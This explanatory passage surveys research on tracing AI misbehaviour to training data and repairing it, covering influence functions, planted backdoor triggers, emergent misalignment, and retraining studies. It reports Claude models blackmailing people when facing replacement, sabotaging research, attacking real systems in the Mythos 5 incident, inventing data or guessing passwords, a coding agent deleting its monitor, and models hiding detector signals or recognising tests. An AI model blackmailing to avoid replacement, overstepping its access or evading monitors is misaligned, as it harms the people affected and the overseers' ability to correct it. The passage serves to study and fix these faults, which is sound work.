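Outsiders have less information for tracing a model's habit to its training. Chinese readers complain that chatbots overuse *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), especially when nobody has suggested X. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) found in *Not X, but When* that five commercial models used the construction between 2.5 and 9.2 times as often as human writers in the same amount of text. Of the 307 models' uses they classified by context, only 1.3% were wrong, while 52.8% were correct but unnecessary, compared with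 a third of the 33 human uses they classified.

They then looked for the source of the habit at three points in training. They first gave five reward models pairs of answers that differed only in whether a sentence said "not X, but Y" or "Y, not X". Where the correction was unnecessary, three of the reward models scored "not X, but Y" higher in 68% to 77% of the pairs that didn't tie. One favoured it less strongly, and one favoured "Y, not X". Two language models acting as judges also tended to favour "not X, but Y", and did so just as much when the context gave no reason for it.

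Next, Peng and colleagues compared saved versions of open models from different stages of training. In all five model families, the construction was more common after fine-tuning on example answers than before. Two families also had versions from a later stage, in which developers train a model on pairs of answers to favour one answer in each pair. In both families, the construction was even more common after this stage. Finally, they checked public datasets of such pairs. The preferred answers were 14.7% more likely than the rejected ones to contain the construction in one dataset and 26.5% more likely in another.

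These findings agree, but they come from different models. The commercial models' training data and rewards aren't public, so Peng and colleagues had to study open models, most of which don't have the habit. Per 10,000 characters, ten of the 12 open versions used the construction less often than the human writers and less than half as often as the commercial model that used it least. The study therefore shows how training could encourage the habit, but not that it did so in the models people complain about.

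Peng and colleagues call their evidence observational and propose a controlled experiment. A researcher would start each run from the same model and change nothing in the training except the answers that contain the construction. If the habit weakened in repeated runs, those answers would be a cause.

### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Such an experiment is straightforward when the suspected cause is a searchable phrase, but often nobody knows what the responsible training examples look like. In emergent misalignment, for instance, a model trained on bad medical advice can give malicious answers on unrelated topics. Training-data attribution tries to find the responsible examples by estimating how a model's behaviour would change if a developer removed an example or gave it more weight.

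The exact answer requires retraining the model without the example, and a separate retraining for every other suspect. Influence functions estimate it from a single trained model. As Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, define it, the influence of a training example *z* on a behaviour *f* is

influence = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

*θ* stands for all the model's weights, and *f*(*θ*) measures the behaviour, for example by how likely the model is to give a set of bad answers. *L*(*z*, *θ*) is the loss on the training example *z*, and ∇ is the gradient, or rate of change with respect to each weight. *H*, the Hessian, is the matrix describing how the gradient of the total training loss changes as the weights change.

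Reading the formula from right to left, the gradient ∇*L* determines the direction in which the example pushes the weights. Multiplying by −*H*⁻¹ gives how far the weights would move against the resistance of the rest of the training data. Multiplying by ∇*f* converts this movement into a change in behaviour. A positive result means that giving the example more weight in training should strengthen the behaviour.

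Suppose a model has one parameter, with *H* = 2, ∇*L* = −4 and ∇*f* = 3. The influence is −3 × ½ × (−4) = 6. If there are 1,000 training examples, deleting this one lowers its weight in the training loss by 1/1,000, so the formula predicts that *f* will fall by 0.006.

*H* is far too large to calculate directly for a real model. For one with 7 billion weights, it would have 49 quintillion entries. Researchers use approximations, but these can still be slow or inaccurate. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried influence functions on a 7-billion-weight model after fine-tuning only a small add-on module. The calculation took 20 hours. It ran out of memory when they fine-tuned all the weights or used a 70-billion-weight model.

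Their alternative, representation gradient tracing, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, compares activations instead of weights. It works as follows:

1. It picks one layer, usually the one where the activations change most from the layer before.
2. For each training example, it records the activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarise what the model has read. It also records the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the answer, which shows how they would have to change to make that answer more likely.
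3. It joins the two lists of numbers into one signature, and does the same for the bad answer under investigation.
4. It ranks the training examples by how closely their signatures point in the same direction as the bad answer's.

This took 22 minutes on the smaller model with the add-on module, and about five hours on the 70-billion-weight one.

Li and colleagues tested the method by planting faulty examples in fine-tuning data. In one test, 250 of 5,000 examples complied with harmful requests. In another, 250 of 5,000 contained the trigger "TY" followed by an insulting answer. In two more, 100 of 1,000 contained a factual error, such as giving silver the symbol for sodium. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B. Each figure is the share of planted examples that the method ranked in the top N, where N is the number planted.

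| Planted examples | Picking at random | Influence functions | Representation gradient tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5% | 10.0% | 98.8% |
| Backdoor | 5% | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| Silver called sodium | 10% | 34.7% | 93.9% |
| Canada called Korea | 10% | 27.6% | 92.0% |

The method can also highlight words within a training example. When a model gave "Na" as the element with atomic number 47, the method highlighted "Na" in a training answer about a Roman silver coin.

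These results are impressive for a search tool, but the tool ranks examples by resemblance, and the planted examples closely resembled the bad answers they caused. An example that looked like the bad answer but had taught the model nothing would also rank high. Li and colleagues say the method still needs testing on subtler problems, such as a bias that builds up from countless examples. Searching the trillions of tokens used in pretraining would also be a major engineering challenge.

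### Does removing influential examples prevent the behaviour?

Li and colleagues didn't delete the examples they found and retrain the models. Without that step, a developer can't be sure that a cleaned dataset would have produced a well-behaved model. Suppose 50 files teach the same habit and any ten are enough. A perfect ranking puts those files in the first 50 places, but deleting the top 20 doesn't remove the habit because 30 remain. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that such redundancy, along with misleadingly similar examples, also makes the rankings less accurate.

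Influence functions predict the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, so their predictions may also be wrong when a developer deletes hundreds of examples and thereby changes the course of training.

Luo and colleagues ranked fine-tuning examples by their influence on whether a model declines to answer questions that have no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world. As a check, they retrained four open models with between 1 and 7 billion weights. The examples that most encouraged declining included a refusal to give a social security number for Alice from Wonderland. Those that most discouraged it included a confident comparison of two pieces of music that the user wasn't sure the model knew.

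The researchers then deleted the examples at one end of the ranking, 2.5% of the data, or doubled their weight, and retrained each model from the same starting point with the remaining data in the same order. The effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes the opposite of what the formula had predicted. Varying the examples' weight didn't produce a clear pattern either.

Rewriting the same examples worked much better than deleting them. The researchers kept the questions but changed the answers. Replacing the answers with polite refusals made the models decline more often, and replacing them with attempts to answer made the models decline less often. Both changes had larger and longer-lasting effects than rewriting randomly chosen examples. The ranking was therefore useful for choosing which examples to change, even though deleting those examples had little effect. A developer who tried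 only deletion would probably have concluded that the ranking was useless.

Deleting training data does sometimes work. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that small subsets of the training data had a disproportionate effect on emergent misalignment, and that removing them changed the models' behaviour predictably. One would expect this if a few examples are responsible and nothing else in the data has the same effect. Declining to answer is a more general habit, which a model could learn from many kinds of example.

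OpenAI found goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, which makes the data a plausible cause of the model's habit of mentioning them. But here too, only training a version without those examples would show whether they were needed. The reward, or the examples mentioning raccoons, might have been enough to sustain the habit.

### A cause that Anthropic never found

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real computer systems during security exercises. These attacks were separate from the incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported. The exercises were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that everything around them was simulated, so they appeared to have made an honest mistake.

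In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation for the most serious case, which involved Claude Mythos 5. Investigators had restarted the model from points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions changed little. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the earlier part of the transcript, were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence selectively to justify continuing, which the company calls biased reasoning. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

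Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning in its training. A classifier flagged mild forms of it in 3.4% of training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late in it. The flagged reasoning often justified breaking a rule on the grounds that the tests wouldn't check. The fall makes it less likely that rewards were steadily strengthening the habit, which should have raised the rate, but it doesn't show where the habit came from.

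One group of training tasks looked more suspicious. They used imitation websites and applications, some of which were broken, making the intended solution unavailable. In response, Mythos 5 sometimes invented data or guessed passwords, and its stated justification was that the site was only a simulation. It did so more often than most other recent models. Anthropic suggests that training in so many simulations may make a model more likely to treat a situation as simulated whenever this is unclear. But such episodes made up only about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training and became rarer as training went on, and those sites were in fact fake. Anthropic says it found no definitive root cause.

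Anthropic did find that some training tasks reduce the problem. In these tasks, a legitimate obstacle makes success impossible, and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this type and another without them. There was weak evidence that the tasks made models lazy, and staff found the version without them much more usable. That version scored only slightly worse on alignment tests, within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it.

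Investigators later took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with a broader set of these tasks. They scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The saved copy averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the retrained one 2.8. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. Their absence can help explain why training didn't remove the biased reasoning, but nobody has established why the saved copy already had it.

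## Can a model be repaired without knowing the cause?

Anthropic never found the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but more training on tasks that reward accepting failure made the bias milder. Developers often have to respond to misbehaviour before an investigation has finished, and some responses work without one.

### Responses ranked by how much they require

The table starts with the response that requires the least knowledge of the cause.

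| Response | What the developer has to know | What it can fix | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model or restore an earlier version | That the alternative is better | Anything that arrived with the new version | Users lose the improvements too, and the earlier version may have the same fault |
| Filter the outputs | What a bad output looks like | Harm from outputs the filter recognises | It misses unfamiliar forms and blocks some good answers |
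| Add an instruction to the prompt | Which behaviour to forbid | Misunderstandings, and habits the model can suppress when told to | The model may not follow it, and it has no effect wherever the prompt is missing |
| Retrain on good behaviour | What the model should have done, in a wide enough range of situations | Tendencies in the weights, whatever their origin | The change may cover only situations like those in the new training data |
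| Remove a reward or data source | Which part of training encouraged the behaviour | The same fault in later models | Another source may teach the same behaviour, and models already trained don't change |
| Edit a component | Which weights or activations to change, and what else depends on them | One fact or behaviour, without full retraining | Other components may compensate, or useful skills may depend on the same weights |

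Restoring an earlier version requires little diagnosis because it undoes every change at once. OpenAI could bring back the old GPT-4o without working out which part of the update had made the model flatter people. Restoring is less useful when every version worth going back to already has the fault, or when a new model has inherited it. This is why OpenAI resorted to instructing GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins.

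The first three responses leave the faulty weights as they were, though they may still be good enough. The last two can fail badly if the developer has the wrong cause. Retraining on good behaviour is the most interesting case, because it changes the model itself but seems to require only examples of what the model should do. (Some backdoor defences require even less, since they work without establishing that there is a backdoor.)

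### Reversing emergent misalignment

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers took a model that had turned broadly malicious after narrow fine-tuning and restored its alignment by training it further on only a few hundred benign examples. A developer could do this without finding the harmful examples or the latents involved.

Repair may take so little because the harmful fine-tuning, on the leading account, only amplifies "persona" latents that the model acquired in pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found support for this in four open models. Steering single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models and brought misaligned ones back almost to normal.

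The researchers then tried to trace those latents to their source. Out of a million web documents from a pretraining collection, the ones most closely connected to the latents were often stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning a model on these documents did not reliably make it misaligned, but fine-tuning it on questions and answers generated from the same content did. Fine-tuning on a document differs from pretraining on it, so the stories may still be the source of the latents. A developer who deleted the stories would be guessing that they were the cause, but steering the latents or retraining the model doesn't require knowing where the latents came from.

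In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested how completely retraining reverses misalignment in three sizes of GPT-4.1. They made some models misaligned by training them on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, and others by training them on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then retrained each model on the same questions with correct answers, or on coding tasks with secure code. To measure harmfulness, they sampled ten answers to each of 320 provocative prompts and counted only the most harmful one. They also asked the models what they would prefer to do in hypothetical situations. All scores run from 0 to 1 and are averaged over the three sizes.

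| | Original | Misaligned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, trivia | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Harmful answers, code | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Harmful intentions, trivia | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Harmful intentions, code | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

Retraining undid less than half of the increase in harmful answers. It undid 90% of the increase in harmful intentions for the trivia models, so a developer who only asked those models about their intentions would have greatly overestimated the repair.

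This result conflicts with OpenAI's less than it appears to. If a model gives a harmful answer 5% of the time, a test that samples one answer per prompt will show a rate of 5%, but a test that takes the worst of ten answers will show 40%. Recovery also varied with model size. The full GPT-4.1 trivia model fell from 0.80 to 0.18, while the smallest code model didn't improve (0.21 before retraining and 0.23 after). However, the researchers trained the smallest models with a learning rate multiplier of 0.1 instead of 2, so gentler training may explain their poor recovery more than size does.

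Vaugrante and colleagues also knew exactly what had caused the fault and chose their retraining data to match it, but much of the harmfulness remained.

### Training on cases like the test

Some of Anthropic's Claude 4 models blackmailed people in fictional tests where they faced replacement, and Anthropic did not know why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

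The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the tests, then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had not misbehaved. This had surprisingly little effect. They then produced new transcripts with an extra instruction, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules, and deleted the instruction before training. In these transcripts the model still acted correctly, but its answers also discussed why.

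In the third, quite different kind of data, a user faces the dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to help achieve a reasonable goal, and asks for advice. The model replies in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
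| Test-like scenarios, good actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as the largest test-like set, though it had only 1/28 as much text. That result depended on Claude revising every answer to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped this step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly lower than with no training.

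The more important difference was on an automated audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on the test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment there, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like scenarios risky because it makes a fault harder to detect without reducing it much.

They also tried training on documents written to resemble ordinary pretraining text. Some discussed the constitution, and others were stories about AIs that behave admirably. The stories weren't aimed at blackmail, and many were about difficult conversations. With a large, well-constructed set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

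### A diagnosis, or just broader training?

Kutasov and colleagues did investigate the cause. They considered three explanations for the blackmail:

- Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless was accidentally rewarding it.
- It was a side effect of other training, such as training for new abilities.
- Safety training hadn't covered such situations, so the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories.

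They now think the last explanation is largely right. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, while the tests had the model act on its own. On one sabotage test, Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as one would expect if its good behaviour were tied to the character it had been trained to play.

Much of their other evidence is that the remedies worked, but a remedy can work without addressing the cause. Stories about good AIs might reduce blackmail even if a badly designed reward had produced it. They also argue that reinforcement learning can't have been the source, because alignment kept improving when they continued it. But that experiment used only tasks that target harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about whether training for other abilities had encouraged the behaviour.

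The diagnosis also did not point clearly to the best remedy. If the model had seen too few situations with tools, the natural fix was to train it on more situations like the tests, but that generalised worst. The best remedy, the advice data, contained only chats, and the researchers found it by trying many datasets and measuring each on tests unlike the training data. The diagnosis did help with a smaller change. The model improved somewhat faster on the tests when the researchers added descriptions of tools to existing chat-based safety tasks, even though the tools were of no use in those tasks.

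*Broadening the training set for alignment* argues for wider training on general grounds, since it is the classic way to make neural networks generalise. A developer can widen either the types of decision in the data or the contexts in which they arise. On this view, the diagnosis "safety training didn't cover this" fits almost any failure, and the remedy is always broader training. To measure how much the diagnosis helped, a developer would have to compare training on data aimed at the suspected gap with training on equally varied and careful data chosen without the diagnosis.

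Training on broad documents about AI behaviour doesn't always help, either. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested this on a model similar to o4-mini. Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, the researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action and another on 230,000 about AIs that choose the wrong one. A third copy skipped this stage. The copies scored in the expected order on multiple-choice questions that closely resembled the documents. However, the first two copies mostly scored about the same on realistic chats, and all three did on agentic tasks.

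On the blackmail test, both sets of documents helped, and the good examples helped more. This partly agrees with Anthropic's result, but it also suggests that some of the benefit comes from reading about AI alignment, however the AIs in the documents behave. Kutasov and colleagues compared training with their stories to training without them, so their experiment can't separate this benefit from that of the good examples. OpenAI also used a different kind of document and deliberately left out safety training, so its result doesn't rule out that good documents and safety training work well together.

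In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team has moved towards finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, partly because of recent incidents in which Claude attacked real people and systems.

### Repair by trial and error

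*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, provides the strongest evidence that a model can be repaired without a diagnosis. They had AI agents repair ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and obedience to instructions hidden in a web page or file. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, and used the scores to choose what to try next. The procedure had no step for finding out why a model had the fault.

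Each fault had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that a method closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. This meant the agents couldn't succeed by improving on some benchmarks and ignoring another. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 0% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 0, while one that closes half of each gap gets 50% on either measure.

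For all ten faults, the top method improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and the repaired models did better than the originals in nearly all the open-ended audits. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. This fits Anthropic's experience with test-like scenarios, and suggests that developers can partly make up for not knowing the cause of a fault by measuring it in several ways.

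Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of many attempts. A more serious limitation is that all ten faults were well known and already had good benchmarks, whereas a company that has just caught its coding agent deleting a monitor has only one example of the fault and no benchmark for it.

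### When a wrong location is worse than none

A developer who does try to find the cause may get it wrong. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) measured the harm this does in a three-step task. A language model translates a legal rule into a logical formula, translates the formula back into English, and translates that English into a second formula. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, at least one step has changed the meaning, but the solver can't show which.

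The researchers applied this to Texas traffic and wildlife laws. When the formulas disagreed, a judge model picked the first faulty step and explained the error. The system then repaired that step and redid the later ones, for up to three rounds. The researchers compared this with repairing a random step and with starting again from the original rule. The table shows how many rules had matching formulas at the end. GPT-5.2 did all the translation and repair.

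| | Traffic (150 rules) | Wildlife (76 rules) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 92 | 51 |
| Repair a random step | 118 | 59 |
| Start again | 127 | 65 |
| Repair the step picked by GPT-5.2 | 124 | 60 |
| Repair the step picked by Claude Opus 4.6 | 136 | 72 |

GPT-5.2 chose to repair the first step in 83% of rounds on the traffic rules and 97% on the wildlife rules. Repairing the first step means redoing the other two, so this amounted to starting again after an extra diagnosis. Repair with diagnosis took about 15 model calls per repaired traffic rule and 26 per wildlife rule, compared with about 11 and 12 for starting again without one. In two further runs, GPT-5.2's choices did no better on average than random ones.

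Changing only the judge made targeted repair the most successful method and the one that used the fewest calls, about 8 on traffic and 6 on wildlife. The researchers ran this version once, but it beat starting again by 9 rules on traffic and 7 on wildlife, well beyond the variation between runs of the other methods.

Most of GPT-5.2's bias came from an instruction to check the steps in order and stop at the first mismatch. Without that instruction, it picked the first step in only 9% and 16% of cases. It usually picked the last step instead, which may be no more accurate. In a small check on rules that Claude had translated, a human expert agreed with Claude's choice in only 7 of 11 cases.

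A simple calculation shows how good a diagnosis has to be. Let *p* be the chance that it is right, *a* the chance that a targeted repair works when it is right, *b* the chance when it is wrong, and *r* the chance that starting again works. Targeted repair is more likely to succeed if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *r*, or *p* > (*r* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

If *a* is 0.8, *b* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.5, the diagnosis has to be right more than half the time. If starting again works 70% of the time instead, the diagnosis has to be right more than 83% of the time. Starting again takes little work for a translated rule, but it is very expensive for a large model, so even an unreliable diagnosis of a large model may be worth trying first.

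Matching formulas can also be wrong, since both can contain the same mistake. Repairing the last step could even be a symptom patch that makes the second formula agree with a first one that was wrong from the start. A separate check for changes in meaning flagged similar shares of the matching traffic rules with Claude as the judge (12.5%) and with GPT-5.2 (13.7%), so there is no sign that the extra successes were symptom patches.

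### Training against an alarm

Penalising a model whenever a detector flags it requires no diagnosis, but, as with the deception probes, it may remove the signal the detector relies on without fixing the fault. Suppose that misbehaving earns the model 2 points on its task, behaving well earns 0, and being flagged subtracts 5. Misbehaving with the signal then scores −3, so training discourages it. Misbehaving without the signal scores 2, which is still better than behaving well, so the reward will reinforce it if the model ever happens to do it during training.

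The fault then remains, and the developer no longer has the warning. Removing the 2 points would eliminate the incentive, but the developer first has to know which part of the reward they come from.

### Telling a repair from a symptom patch

A model passes the test it originally failed whether the developer has repaired the cause or only patched the symptom, so rerunning that test can't distinguish the two. Useful evidence has to be likely after a repair and unlikely after a patch.

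Suppose a model is equally likely to have been repaired or patched, and that a repaired model would pass a new test 95% of the time and a patched one 40%. A pass raises the probability of a repair to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40), or about 70%. Passing a second test with the same pass rates raises it to about 85%, but only if that test is independent of the first. If the second test is a reworded copy of the first, the probability stays close to 70%.

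The most direct way to test a repair is to try the model in new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the test-like scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. Yet Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. A developer who suspects a particular cause can test the model where that cause is most likely to make the fault reappear, even if the repair didn't use the diagnosis. Otherwise, the developer has to vary the new situations in as many ways as possible, such as by changing the tools, the wording and the role the model plays.

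Audits should come from people or programs that had no part in choosing the repair. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to decide which methods to test further, so they treated the open-ended audits, which hadn't influenced that decision, as the real test. An audit also loses much of its value if the model recognises it. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. The model might have behaved well only because it noticed it was being tested, so Anthropic's researchers also examined it while steering its activations to reduce that awareness. Even after 100 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

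Further training can expose a fault that has only been suppressed, as the relearning tests did for edited facts. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide dangerous cybersecurity knowledge instead of removing it. The benefit of Kutasov and colleagues' constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training was for harmlessness, which should have helped anyway. In a harder test, OpenAI trained its models on mathematics, coding and reasoning, after which the differences between them tended to disappear.

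If the misbehaviour returns after the new training, the repair may have failed to remove the fault, or the training may have taught it again. To help tell which, the developer could give the same training to a similar model that never had the fault. If only the repaired model misbehaves, the repair probably didn't remove the fault.

A loose check can miss damage to other behaviour. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if the confidence interval for the repaired model's score on a general test fell entirely below the original model's score. With 200 questions and a score of 60%, that interval extends almost 7 points either way, so a model could lose 5 points and still pass. A developer who cares about losses of that size needs more questions, as well as tests of the skills most closely related to the fault. For a model trained not to delete its monitor, one such test would check whether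 it still deletes files that really are unnecessary.
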